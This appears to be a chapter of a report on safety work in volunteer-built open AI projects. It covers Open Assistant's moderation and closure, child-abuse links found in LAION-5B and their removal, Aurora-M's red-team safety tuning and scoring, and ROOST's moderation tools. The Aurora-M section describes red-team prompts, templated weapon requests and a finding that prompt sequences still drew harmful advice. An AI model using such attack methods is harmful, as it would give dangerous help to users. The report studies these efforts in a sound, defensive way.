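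The volunteers ranked answers that people had written, whereas OpenAI had collected rankings of its model's answers. Kilcher and colleagues thought this might partly explain why RLHF improved their models less than it had improved OpenAI's. The difference probably mattered for safety too, because volunteers who follow the guidelines seldom write the confident falsehoods or harmful advice that a model may produce. The reward model would therefore have had few examples of such answers being ranked low.

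### Deleting messages and stopping trees

Three volunteers normally reviewed each message. They could mark it as spam or as containing hate speech, sexual content or personal data, and rate qualities such as politeness and violence on a five-point scale. The software automatically removed messages that several people had marked as spam, and replies with more than four red flags. Messages with other serious labels went to human moderators.

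Moderators could delete a single message or everything a user had written, at their discretion. They also had a "Trollboard", which ranked users by the reports, down-votes and negative labels they had received. Users heavily outnumbered moderators, and Kilcher and colleagues found that the Trollboard helped moderators start with the users most likely to be causing trouble.

The final dataset, OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, is the best record of how much they removed. It covers 208,584 messages up to November 5, 2023. Of these, 19,296 (about 9%) had failed review or been deleted, including 5,414 that were deleted. Moderators or the software stopped 3,089 of the 70,642 trees; the software did so when too many volunteers had skipped a message. Another 1,708 trees ended because of low-quality messages.

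These figures are much larger than the number of harmful messages. Many of the rejected messages were just poor quality, and a wrong language tag was another frequent reason for deletion.

Whether a conversation tree got finished depended on how many active volunteers spoke its language. About three quarters of the 85,115 English messages are in finished trees, compared with 24 of the 1,635 Korean messages and one of the 763 Swedish ones. Many of the messages outside finished trees are probably single prompts that nobody answered.

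### Human labels and an automatic detector

Kilcher and colleagues compared the volunteers' decisions with Detoxify's toxicity scores. They limited the comparison to English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian, which Detoxify supports and which made up over 83% of the messages. Each of three human labels (hate speech, sexual content and "not appropriate") correlated with at least one of Detoxify's categories. But the guidelines explained that a prompt was "not appropriate" if it lacked a clear request, so that label is a poor measure of toxicity.

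They also compared average scores for 3,422 messages that volunteers or moderators had removed and 71,359 that stayed in the dataset.

| Detoxify category | Removed messages | Retained messages |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 4.63% | 0.99% |
| Obscenity | 1.97% | 0.57% |
| Threats | 0.41% | 0.10% |
| Insults | 2.09% | 0.72% |
| Attacks on identity | 0.65% | 0.12% |
| Sexually explicit text | 1.39% | 0.18% |

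Kilcher and colleagues took the difference as proof that moderation worked. It shows that the removed messages were worse on average, but volunteers could still have missed most of the bad ones. Reading the toxicity scores as probabilities gives about 158 toxic messages among those removed and about 705 among those retained. These estimates are very rough because tiny scores on thousands of harmless messages add up. It would have been better to have people reread a random sample of the retained messages, much as BigCode's team checked some of its paid workers' labels by hand. Open Assistant is not known to have published such a check.

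The scores for removed messages were low too, since volunteers removed many messages for reasons unrelated to toxicity. Some contained factual errors or poor grammar, and others were acceptable replies to deleted messages. A toxicity detector therefore could not have replaced the volunteers. It would give a low score to a polite answer with dangerous medical advice, the kind of answer the guidelines were meant to prevent.

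### Who set the standard

The project surveyed its volunteers through Discord and received 270 answers. The respondents' median age was 26, and 89.1% identified as male. About 40% had never contributed to an open-source project before, so Open Assistant brought new people into open source. More than 95% were glad to have taken part, though about 41% found the tasks repetitive. The respondents made up only about 2% of the volunteers, and those on Discord were probably among the keenest.

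A small number of power users also produced a significant share of the dataset. Kilcher and colleagues warned that the data probably over-represents these people's values and interests. This affects moderation as well as style, since a few hundred young men may agree about what is rude or sexually inappropriate even if most users disagree. Voting can filter out one person's odd judgment, but not a bias that most voters share. English and Spanish made up about 71% of the messages. Spanish was so common largely because well-known figures in the Spanish machine learning community had publicized the project.

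Kilcher and colleagues recommended the models for academic research only and cautioned that some unsafe content had probably escaped moderation. They urged researchers to test any model for safety and bias before building on it, and noted that current alignment methods can make certain biases worse. They hoped that an open dataset would let others improve the filtering in public, but the project soon had trouble finding people to do the filtering or to accept corrections.

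### Running out of volunteers

*Website handle server errors more gracefully* (Good First Issue, 2023) reports that one of Open Assistant's chat models went down around June 25, 2023, when the service passed about 3,000 simultaneous requests. Three days later the whole site was frequently unavailable. The task of handling such errors better was still open in 2026, and nobody had taken it on.

Meanwhile, the supply of new data had fallen sharply. Volunteers added nearly 1,900 messages a day between mid-January and the first dataset's cutoff on April 12, but only about 230 a day from then until November. The excitement about ChatGPT had faded, and once the project's chatbot was running, many people probably preferred using it to writing the assistant's replies themselves.

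By autumn the organizers had said little in public, and some supporters were angry. One of them, JuliaBonita, opened issue 3713 on the project's tracker, titled *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*. In it, JuliaBonita accused the team of hiding while speculation spread and of destroying enthusiasm that had taken many months to build. JuliaBonita blamed poor leadership more than lack of money, arguing that leaders who explain their problems honestly attract support, and warned that a silent collapse would make people hesitate to volunteer for other open AI projects.

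A contributor, andrewm4894, agreed that communication had been poor but objected to the tone. The contributor wrote that "funding stuff like this is hard and expensive" and that the people involved were basically all volunteers with jobs and lives to attend to. The organizers had posted an update on Discord on September 28. JuliaBonita replied that very few people who cared about Open Assistant used Discord, and that important news belonged on the project's homepage.

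JuliaBonita had a point about the homepage, since posting a notice there takes a few minutes and no funding. The claim that money and support follow good communication is much weaker. Honest updates might have attracted a new maintainer but would not have paid for the servers. andrewm4894 thought this was JuliaBonita's first issue on the tracker, so the post may be better evidence about how the project's followers felt than about the people who had built it. But at least two other commenters agreed with most of the post.

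### The announcement

On October 24, 2023, Yannic Kilcher announced in a video that Open Assistant was finished. According to Willison's *OpenAssistant is Completed*, Kilcher called the project a success because other teams were already training on its dataset. He also said that running the infrastructure and the moderation teams took more effort than the organizers could still justify.

An organizer explained more bluntly in issue 3713 that all the founders had other obligations and that not enough qualified volunteers wanted to contribute or take over the management. The organizer invited JuliaBonita to get in touch about managing and reviving the project, but no revival followed. The offer came after the decision to close, so it is hard to know whether an earlier public appeal would have found someone to run it.

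Volunteers are less likely to keep doing moderation than any other part of this work. A good answer remains useful after its writer leaves, but a moderator who leaves has to be replaced. Moderators also have little to show for a week in which nothing went wrong. Points and leaderboards rewarded people for finishing tasks on the site, but the organizers still had to recruit moderators and keep the team going.

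### Finished or abandoned

The organizers' claim of success is strongest for the data. They originally aimed for 50,000 good examples, and volunteers had passed that number of replies by April 2023. The project also trained and released reward models and RLHF models, completing the basic steps it had copied from OpenAI, though it used rankings of human answers instead of model answers. In *SDS 733*, a November 2023 podcast with Jon Krohn, Kilcher called the data the main success. He said that other people could easily train models by then, and that the project had made good use of a special moment when people were willing to contribute.

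But the founders had promised far more than a dataset. OpenAssistant's early slides described an assistant that would run on consumer hardware, search the web and become "the single, unifying platform" between people and all other computer systems, and the homepage described a revolution. The project ended having achieved little of this. LAION acknowledges in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that even the smallest models are challenging to run on consumer hardware, so most people who had used the free chatbot could not easily run their own copy. One commenter on issue 3713 complained that their graphics card had 11 gigabytes of memory, while the models seemed to need 24 or more.

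The two sides were therefore judging the project by different promises. It is fair to call the first dataset "completed", but generous to say the same of Open Assistant as a whole. "Abandoned" is too harsh, because the team kept collecting data until November and published it the following month.

Closing the chatbot was probably the right decision for safety, and the organizers should have said so sooner. A public service with too few moderators and no proven filter would have been worse than no service, and closing it ended the need to monitor users.

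Kilcher's view of alignment also helps explain what the project did not attempt. He told Krohn that he was a big fan of alignment in the sense of an assistant doing what people ask. He did not know how to engage with debates about preventing AI from destroying humanity, which he thought turned into philosophy almost at once. The paper's title refers to democratizing alignment, but the project had never planned research on preventing AI from destroying humanity and so did not abandon any.

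### What the project left undone

Several safety tasks were unfinished when Open Assistant closed. Kilcher and colleagues had planned to collect rankings of their own models' answers, which would have let volunteers penalize the faults those models actually had. No such collection is known to have followed, so this task counts as dropped, as does a promised update to a very preliminary test of one model's political leanings. In the final dataset, the first prompts of 4,319 trees had not been fully reviewed.

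Developers had started connecting the automatic check on users' messages to the rest of the software, but were evidently still working on it. LAION's *Releases* records a change that let the chat software report a safety intervention to the main server, along with support for opting out of data sharing.

The way the project published rejected messages also raises a privacy problem. Kilcher and colleagues wrote that deleted messages were not exported for training, but OpenAssistant released deleted and rejected messages from the first dataset in a separate file, and did the same with the second. These files are useful to anyone who wants to train a spam filter or study the moderators' decisions. But if a moderator deleted a message because it contained somebody's home address, publishing the message would still expose the address. The dataset descriptions do not mention removing such messages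 before release.

### The data and models in 2026

Nobody appears to be responsible for maintaining the models and datasets. In March 2026, LAION's page still offered the models and three datasets, with a warning that some of the models can give poor or undesirable answers. The dataset pages list a LAION email address, a Discord server and the GitHub tracker as contacts, but no individual.

Andreas Köpf, the other driving force behind the project, began uploading the final dataset on December 24, 2023, according to the history of OpenAssistant's *oasst2* (2023). The OpenAssistant data files had not changed by October 2025. In *Prepare oasst2 dataset*, a contributor proposed adding a notebook to show how the team prepared the data, but maintainers had not merged it by June 2024. Köpf now leads another AI project, Open-Thought, according to *Interview Andreas Köpf*, published by SPRIND, Germany's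 agency for breakthrough innovation.

The project's issue tracker has been quiet but never formally closed. Ecosyste.ms counted 291 open issues and pull requests in March 2025. At that time, the project's front page carried a notice that Open Assistant was finished, above older text inviting readers to log in and start chatting. Some people evidently tried to, since Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / LAION-AI/Open-Assistant issues and pull requests* includes the reports "website is not active" and "can't open the page", both still open in early 2025.

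Other people continue to build on the data without supervision from the project. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.oasst* downloads the April 2023 file that contains every tree, including those that moderators had stopped. Unless the code filters these out at another step, a model trained with it could learn from conversations the moderators had tried to exclude. A user called Undi95 published *oasst2_toxic*, a set of messages from the second dataset that, judging by the file's name, were selected for toxicity. Someone could use it to build a better filter or to train an abusive chatbot.

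## LAION: illegal images in a volunteer-built dataset

LAION, which hosted Open Assistant, is better known for two collections of captioned images, LAION-400M and LAION-5B. Its members tried to filter illegal images out of both before releasing them. In December 2023 a Stanford researcher reported that LAION-5B still contained about a thousand confirmed links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew both datasets and published a cleaned version of LAION-5B eight months later.

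### How volunteers listed the web's images

OpenAI trained CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, on 400 million captioned images, but never published the dataset. The largest open collections had around 10 million. In August 2021, *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021) announced a public substitute with 413 million captioned images.

The volunteers started from Common Crawl's web archive and looked for images with alt text, the short description that a page supplies for people who cannot see the picture. Their software downloaded each image and used CLIP to turn the image and its text into two lists of numbers, u and v. It then calculated

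similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

which is higher when the text fits the image better. The software dropped every pair that scored below 0.3. LAION published the web addresses, captions and scores of the rest, but not the pictures, so anyone who wants to train a model has to download them from the original websites. Those who ran the software, according to Schuhmann, included LAION's members, a Reddit group of data hoarders, and some friends and relatives who had no idea what the project was.

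LAION-5B followed in 2022, with 5.85 billion image-text pairs, 2.3 billion of them in English (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022). Unpaid researchers and developers built it, and Hugging Face and Stability AI sponsored the work. At the time, it was more than 20 times larger than any other public set of English captions.

Developers used both datasets widely. Researchers reproduced CLIP with LAION-400M and came close to OpenAI's results. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on parts of LAION-5B. Google used LAION-400M for its first Imagen model, which it never released.

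### Tags, warnings and a contact form

LAION mostly tagged sexual and violent pictures and left them in, much as EleutherAI had left objectionable text in the Pile. Schuhmann and colleagues wanted users to decide what to exclude, and they hoped safety researchers would study the rest. They did try to remove illegal material.

For LAION-400M, the software used CLIP to compare each image with a list of categories, some of them sexual. It tagged an image "NSFW" (not safe for work) if the two closest categories were both sexual, and "unsure" if only one was. It then deleted any image with either tag whose caption or content seemed related to children. Schuhmann reported that this step removed many harmless images, which he considered acceptable because there were plenty more to collect.

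The volunteers checked 3,456 samples by hand. Twelve were sexual, and the tagger had missed eight of them. Schuhmann concluded that such images were too rare to be an issue. But at that rate, the tagger would have missed almost a million sexual images in a dataset of 413 million, though this is a rough estimate because it is based on only eight images. The filter for illegal images also seems to have examined only tagged images, so it would not have caught any that the tagger missed.

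LAION's members built a better tagger of sexual images for LAION-5B. They collected about 682,000 example images and trained a first version, which caught 96% of the sexual images in a test and wrongly flagged 8% of the others. They then switched to a simpler design based on CLIP. According to the datasheet for *LAION-5B*, they avoided commercial tools so that everything would be open source. This ruled out Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the standard tool for recognizing known abuse images, because it is not open.

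A tagger of this kind estimates what a picture shows. It cannot recognize a specific image already known to the police, and it is poor at judging age. David Thiel, who later wrote the Stanford report, explained the age problem in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. He said LAION had filtered for words such as "underaged", a legal concept that an image model has not really learned.

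LAION also told people to use the data only for academic research, and warned in the datasheet that "under no circumstance" should anyone put a model into production using the dataset as it was. These restrictions were only advice, because LAION chose a license that allowed any use. BigScience, by contrast, wrote its restrictions into BLOOM's license. Schuhmann and colleagues also presented Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, as evidence that LAION's data was useful.

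Anyone who found a problem could write to LAION or fill in a form to have the link removed. The team also asked the University of Washington whether the work needed an ethics review, and the university said it didn't. Reviewers for the conference that published the paper found no serious ethical issues either, so people outside LAION underestimated the danger too.

### Two years of warnings

LAION's leaders knew that their filter might have missed illegal images. In 2021 a researcher asked about this on the group's Discord server, and Richard Vencu, the lead engineer, replied that they had tried to remove such images but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reproduces the exchange.

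Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe published the first outside audit, *Multimodal datasets* (2021), that October, less than two months after LAION-400M came out. They typed ordinary words into LAION's search page. Words with even a faint link to women, such as "aunty" or "Latina", brought up pornography, and some results showed rape. They also searched the captions for "Desi", a word that refers to South Asian people. Of 34,516 matches, 34% had a term such as "porn" or "sex" in the caption or web address. LAION's tagger had marked only 164 of these as NSFW and 9,327 as unlikely to be NSFW. The list of terms also included "hot" and "adult", so some of those pictures were probably harmless, but the tags were unreliable.

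Birhane and colleagues also found a fault in the similarity filter. They used CLIP to score a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins against two captions. The caption describing her as an astronaut scored 0.28, and the one describing her as a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. With its threshold of 0.3, LAION's filter would have discarded the astronaut caption and kept the other.

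They also warned that datasets collected this way capture illegal content, including images of sexual abuse, and that a model might memorize it. Finding such content is far harder than collecting it. LAION estimated on its fundraising page that $5,000 would add at least a billion samples. Birhane and colleagues described nausea and headaches from looking through the results. They suggested releasing such data, if at all, under a license that allows only non-commercial research.

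LAION took some of this advice. Schuhmann and colleagues cite the audit as the reason for the improved tags and agree that the data is suitable only for research. But they kept the permissive license and released a dataset 14 times as large.

A more specific warning came in August 2022, when someone reported an entry in LAION-5B to Hugging Face because its caption seemed to describe child abuse. One of the dataset's engineers answered in March 2023 that the link was dead and that he had removed it anyway. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who noticed the report, told 404 Media that the seven-month delay was "highly questionable". After Champandard raised the matter publicly, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who had led work on BigScience's privacy filter, replied that people had spent a lot of time looking for such material and had found none. She also objected that some of her colleagues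 were being attacked as if they were pedophiles.

A month before the Stanford report, *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) examined hateful text in LAION's captions. It also cited a finding that nearly 30% of the English image-text pairs in LAION-5B were duplicates. Models are more likely to reproduce duplicated images, as they are with duplicated text.

### The Stanford report

Thiel worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the misuse of technology. He began the study around September 2023 after a tip from Champandard. The links in the tip produced no matches, but Thiel decided to check the dataset systematically.

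Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* describes how Thiel searched LAION-5B for known abuse images. Child-protection organizations keep lists of hashes, digital fingerprints computed from such images. Thiel had outside services compare images in the dataset with these lists, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) confirmed matches where it could. The Stanford researchers never looked at the images. Some of the material came from mainstream social media and popular pornography sites.

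In December 2023, Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* reported 3,226 suspected items of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), of which outside experts had confirmed 1,008. He examined more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). That is only about half a percent of the dataset, but his count can't simply be scaled up to estimate the total, because he started with the entries most likely to be illegal.

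Thiel still considered his figures a significant undercount. About 30% of the links he checked were already dead, and the hash lists are incomplete. He told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the true number was two to five times as high.

The images' effect on the models is less clear. A model may be able to produce abuse images without having seen any, because it can combine what it has learned about adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children. Thiel thought the real abuse images probably still had some influence. He believed most of the harm came from the models rather than the dataset, especially from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the thousands of versions people had made from it. Fortune (2023) reported that he advised websites to stop offering any of these models that lacked safeguards.

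### Who is allowed to look

Mitchell could say that nobody had found anything partly because hardly anyone was allowed to check. In the United States, searching for, viewing or possessing such images is a federal crime, even for someone who wants to remove them, and most other countries also ban them. Thiel said people in the field had known about the problem to some degree, but only from anecdotes.

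The exceptions are narrow. C3P can view and verify images. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that gets abuse images taken offline, works under an agreement with the public prosecutor. Two researchers at Purdue University told 404 Media that local police had deputized them and that they do this work in a secure law-enforcement facility with surveillance cameras.

Volunteer projects usually benefit from having many reviewers, but LAION could not safely use them to find illegal images. Open Assistant could ask thousands of people to check messages for abuse, and more reviewers improved the result. Asking thousands of people to check LAION-5B would have exposed them to prosecution as well as trauma. LAION encouraged users in its papers to explore the data and report anything its filters had missed. This was a sensible way to find racist captions, but many people could not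 lawfully search for abuse images.

Software alone doesn't solve the problem, because the groups that hold the hash lists decide who may use them. Stanford had access to PhotoDNA, but Thiel recalled that it was limited by default to about five requests a second. At that speed, checking all of LAION-5B would take 37 years. A project of this size needs either the lists themselves or a partner that will run the comparison, and both require an agreement between organizations.

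Such an agreement takes few people and little effort compared with downloading billions of pictures, but somebody had to realize early on that LAION needed outside help. Thiel said that LAION could have filtered out every known abuse image if it had consulted a child-safety organization while collecting the data. This is probably too optimistic, since an image may change slightly as people copy it, but LAION could certainly have removed many.

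### The cleaned dataset

LAION took its datasets offline on December 19, "in an abundance of caution", and defended its original filters as rigorous (LAION, 2023). It said it was already working with the Internet Watch Foundation to find illegal content. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it said European privacy law required the abuse images to be deleted immediately. It later urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspected links.

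LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on August 30, 2024 (LAION, 2024). The cleanup depended on hashes that LAION had computed in early 2023 for all the images in LAION-5B, so that nobody could corrupt a model by swapping the picture at a listed address. LAION could compare those hashes with lists of known abuse images and delete the matching links without opening any of them.

The lists arrived between February and April 2024. The IWF's 2.2 million hashes produced only 18 matches, C3P's 14 million produced 1,129, and Thiel's produced 1,714, many of which overlapped with the others. In total, LAION removed 2,236 links. LAION had been working with the IWF before the Stanford report, but that partnership alone would not have been enough, because the IWF's list would have missed nearly all of the images.

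LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of illegal images, because many of the links were probably dead, and says it refutes claims that there were many thousands. That is too strong, and the figure is better read as the number of exact matches that LAION could find and remove. The hashes match only exact copies of known images, so any change to a file prevents a match, and new material cannot match at all. LAION could match only 1,714 of the 3,114 hashes that Thiel had supplied.

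If LAION had removed only the links to illegal images, anyone with an old copy of the dataset could have compared the two versions and used the missing links to find the images. LAION therefore also removed tens of millions of other links, mostly to material that its tagger classified as sexual, to hide which ones were illegal. One version of Re-LAION-5B leaves out about 65 million links, and a stricter one about 176 million. People who want either version must state their affiliation and agree to use it for research.

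LAION also removed 399 links to photographs of children that Human Rights Watch had reported as a privacy risk. The photographs were not abuse images, and LAION said it could confirm private information in only some of them.

### Openness as a defense

LAION argues that open datasets are safer because anyone can inspect them. Thiel largely agreed. He told Hendrix that his study was possible only because LAION had been open about its data, and he suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees. Human Rights Watch (2024) made the same point about its own research and noted that companies' private datasets "continue to go unexamined". Even Birhane and colleagues had praised LAION for showing outsiders the kind of data that large companies keep hidden.

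This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the data should have stayed secret, but not to the complaint that LAION ignored warnings. LAION had known since 2021 that illegal images might remain, and it could have checked the images against hash lists before publishing the dataset just as openly. Thiel told 404 Media that LAION had made an attempt "that was not nearly enough", apparently without consulting child-safety experts. Openness also made the mistake harder to correct, since LAION could not recall the copies that other people had downloaded.

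LAION-5B had been public for about 21 months when Stanford's study came out. Anyone could download it, but almost nobody had both the legal means and a reason to check it. Opening a dataset to inspection does little about this kind of harm unless someone with the necessary authority decides to check.

LAION objected to learning of the study from a Bloomberg journalist one day before publication, when Stanford had known about the images for weeks or months. Security researchers normally warn the organization first so that it can fix the fault, and with earlier notice LAION would have taken the links offline sooner. But Champandard had gone to Stanford because he could not get anyone to act on what he had found, so LAION's handling of reports was part of the reason for the short notice.

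### Later audits and a court case

Thiel commended LAION for significant improvements when it released the cleaned dataset, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Human Rights Watch said the work proved that children's personal data can be removed from a training set. But the group had reviewed less than 0.0001% of the dataset and expected that many more identifiable children remained in it. The cleanup also does not change models that developers had already trained on the old version.

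Researchers still use and audit LAION's data. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) labels people throughout the dataset, which earlier studies had covered only in part. The labels let researchers trace a model's biases back to its training images. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes LAION's datasets as the most common open data for reproducing CLIP.

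The courts have so far dealt with copyright. Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, asked LAION in 2023 to remove his pictures, and LAION billed him $979 for making an unjustified claim. He sued and lost in Hamburg in September 2024, then lost again on appeal in December 2025. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* explains that German law lets non-commercial researchers copy works to analyze them automatically, and that the appeal court applied this exception to LAION. According to CEPIC's summary of the reasoning, the fact that companies can also use the dataset did not count against LAION, because open release makes research results available to everyone.

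Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing of Kneschke's further appeal for September 3, 2026, and will rule on December 17, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). If LAION wins, other non-commercial groups in Germany will have a firmer legal basis for building such datasets. The ruling will not settle who is responsible when a link in a dataset leads to an illegal image.

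## Aurora-M and ROOST: open projects with safety as a stated aim

Unlike the earlier LAION and Open Assistant, Aurora-M and ROOST made safety one of their stated aims. Aurora-M is a multilingual language model that a volunteer collaboration published in 2024, after training it partly on examples of safe answers. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit whose staff develop free software for moderating online platforms. If these two projects finished the kinds of task that earlier projects left undone, working in the open does not by itself explain why the earlier projects didn't finish them.

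### Familiar people and reused data

Work on Aurora-M began in spring 2023 in an open-source community called MDEL and at Ontocord, the company behind BigScience's unused privacy tool. *Aurora-M* (Mishra, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024), the blog post that announced the model, describes an open-source effort that included volunteers from academia and industry. At least 11 of the research paper's 45 authors had also helped write the BLOOM paper. One of them, Huu Nguyen of Ontocord, had also worked on Open Assistant.

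The group was able to build a model with 15 billion parameters because it started from StarCoderPlus, a relative of BigCode's StarCoder. It trained StarCoderPlus further on 435 billion tokens of computer code and of text in English, Finnish, Hindi, Japanese and Vietnamese. The training data included Open Assistant's conversations and part of the Pile. A Finnish computing center donated time on the LUMI supercomputer. The research paper *Aurora-M* (Nakamura, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) reports that training took 48 days on 128 processors.

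### A government order as a task list

On October 30, 2023, the White House issued an executive order on AI that covered red-teaming and named specific dangers, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Aurora-M's developers released a preview of their model less than three months later, on January 24, 2024, so they must have adopted the order as a guide when the project was well under way.

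Aurora-M's developers had no clear legal duty under the order. As they read it, only developers of "dual-use foundation models" had to report on red-teaming. These were models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at dangerous tasks, and the developers were unsure whether theirs qualified. The government had also not yet published detailed guidelines. According to the safety dataset's page, they followed the order's concerns "as an exercise". Nakamura and colleagues write that developers of open models, especially multilingual ones, often overlook compliance with new AI rules.

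The executive order probably also saved Aurora-M's volunteers time, because they could start from an existing list of harms, whereas BigScience's members had spent months agreeing on an ethical charter. The disadvantage was that the list came from the US government. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their standard was US-centered and that what counts as safe or lawful differs between cultures.

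### How five people reviewed the answers

The developers wrote the safety examples as pairs, each with a request and a suitable answer:

1. They took conversations in which people had deliberately tried to get harmful answers from Anthropic's AI assistants. They kept only the first request from each and selected roughly 4,000 that matched the order's concerns.
2. They added requests made from templates, for example by inserting different weapons into the same sentence.
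3. OpenAI's GPT-4 drafted safe answers. Many were bare refusals, so the partly trained Aurora-M expanded some of them into explanations.
4. Five of the paper's authors reviewed and edited a subset of about 1,000 answers.

The developers included some requests that only looked dangerous, to teach the model not to refuse everything. They also added questions about caste prejudice, because Anthropic's data hardly covered it and the model was meant for Hindi speakers among others.

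Nakamura and colleagues describe all of the roughly 5,000 pairs as human-reviewed, but some got much more attention than others. The dataset's page lists 6,161 entries, apart from a later addition. Of these, 3,997 consist mostly of GPT-4's answers. Another 1,080 concern chemical, nuclear, biological and radiological dangers, and the developers only spot-checked them because most were simple refusals. People edited the remaining 1,084 more closely. Five volunteers could hardly have rewritten everything, but they might have spent more of their time on the weapons category, where a bad answer could do the most damage. Mistakes got through on harmless subjects too. The developers noticed only after training that an answer about where it is illegal for civilians to wear camouflage was wrong.

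They mixed these examples with other instructions and web text in the second stage of training. This was simpler than Open Assistant's plan for a separate safety classifier, which someone would have had to connect to a chat service and keep running. Anyone who downloads the red-teamed model gets the safety training with it, but the group also released two versions without safety tuning, as Nguyen pointed out when he announced the models.

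The developers also masked government ID numbers and other sensitive information in the web text, a task that BigScience's privacy group could not manage. Nakamura and colleagues mention this masking only for the second stage, which accounted for 58 billion of the 435 billion tokens.

### What the tests measured

To test the model, the developers wrote 40 English prompts on subjects such as privacy, malware and misinformation. They translated them into six other languages, for a total of 280. Four of the authors then scored the answers. A harmful answer got −2 points, a harmless but unhelpful one got 1, and an answer that was both harmless and helpful got 2. The final score was

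score = 100 × points earned ÷ highest possible points

This formula can give the same score to a safe but useless model and to one that gives harmful answers a quarter of the time. A model that unhelpfully refused all 40 prompts would earn 40 of 80 points, or 50%, and so would a model that gave 30 good answers and 10 harmful ones.

Nakamura and colleagues report considerably less harmful output after the second stage, both on their own prompts and on existing safety tests, but they show the safety scores only in charts. Harmful output also fell in German, although German was not a target language and most of the safety examples were in English. They also found that more training examples could improve the model's answers on cyberattacks, privacy, and technology with both peaceful and military uses.

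The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the safety examples. The red-teamed model was also trained on many ordinary instructions and conversations, which alone might have made its answers more sensible. The group's other fine-tuned model, which had no safety tuning, would have been a useful control. The scorers were judging their own project's model, and one of them had helped edit the training answers.

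The table gives exact average scores on standard tests of general ability. The tests differ between languages, so the rows are not comparable.

| Language | StarCoderPlus | Aurora-M (red-teamed) | Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 47.3 | 52.9 | 54.0 |
| Finnish | 34.9 | 51.8 | 45.7 |
| Hindi | 30.4 | 34.2 | 30.1 |
| Japanese | 30.3 | 36.9 | 39.6 |
| Vietnamese | 32.4 | 37.4 | 36.3 |

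Aurora-M beat the model it started from in every language and scored close to it on programming tests. The safety training evidently did not ruin the model for other uses, a common worry about training a model to refuse.

### After the order

The US government rescinded the executive order in January 2025. That month a conference published *Aurora-M* under a new title that didn't mention the order (Nakamura, Mishra and colleagues, 2025). The examples kept most of their value, since a request for help with a cyberattack is just as dangerous under any government.

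The group has done some maintenance on the dataset. It added 120 trickier examples, written after it trained the model, and put a notice about the order on the dataset's page. It held back the 280 test prompts while it decided how to release them, but offered them to open-source researchers on request. Few people seem to use the dataset, whose page showed 44 downloads in a month.

MDEL's *The First Open Source Biden-Harris Executive Order Red-teamed Multilingual Model* (2024) calls the model an "experimental research version" and shows that a suitable series of prompts could still get it to give harmful advice. Nakamura and colleagues planned to apply their method to stronger models and recommended red-teaming for other countries' laws.

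### ROOST takes over existing tools

A coalition of technology companies and foundations launched ROOST at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, according to Common Crawl's *Opening the Gates to Online Safety* (2025). ROOST (2026) reports initial funding of $28 million, roughly 700 times what BigCode spent on labels for its privacy filter. Platformer reported in *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* that online platforms had laid off many of their safety workers in the two years before the launch. ROOST's staff include a chief operating officer, a chief technology officer and a manager for its open-source community.

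In July 2025, ROOST (2025) announced two tools, Osprey and Coop. Osprey lets a platform write rules for spotting abuse and apply them as events happen. Discord, whose chat service EleutherAI and LAION used, built Osprey and donated it. Coop organizes the work of human moderators, and ROOST built it on technology acquired from the company Cove. Both projects therefore began with working software, so ROOST avoided the stage where EleutherAI's Minetest project got stuck.

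Coop puts reported material in queues for moderators, compares images with lists of known abuse images, and helps platforms report what they find. A tool like this might have saved Open Assistant's volunteers some work, but the project would still have been short of moderators. A group like LAION would also still need permission to use the lists.

ROOST's staff publish a roadmap, and the organization has a technical design committee. Outsiders can discuss plans on GitHub, send code or join Coop's public working group, which meets every two weeks, according to ROOST's *Coop 1.0*. Much of the roadmap is dull work of the kind that EleutherAI's founders found people would not do without pay. Current plans for Coop include fixing memory leaks, handling database failures better and writing release checklists.

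ROOST planned a "shadow mode" for Osprey in 2026 that would let platforms test a rule before using it on real traffic. Open Assistant needed something similar for its safety classifier. Its developers could have spent a week watching which messages the classifier flagged, then decided whether the false alarms were acceptable.

### A moderation model with replaceable rules

In October 2025 OpenAI and ROOST released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models for classifying text. An ordinary classifier learns a fixed set of labels, so changing the rules usually requires retraining it. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a moderator supplies a written policy along with the message. The model reasons about how the policy applies, then gives a label and an explanation. A forum that wanted to let nurses discuss drug doses, for example, could rewrite a paragraph of its policy instead of collecting thousands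 of new examples.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the models applied several policies to each text at once. An answer counted only if it was correct under every policy. The larger model was right 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the general-purpose models they came from and 43.2% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. The strict scoring partly explains these low figures. For example, a model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 47% of the time.

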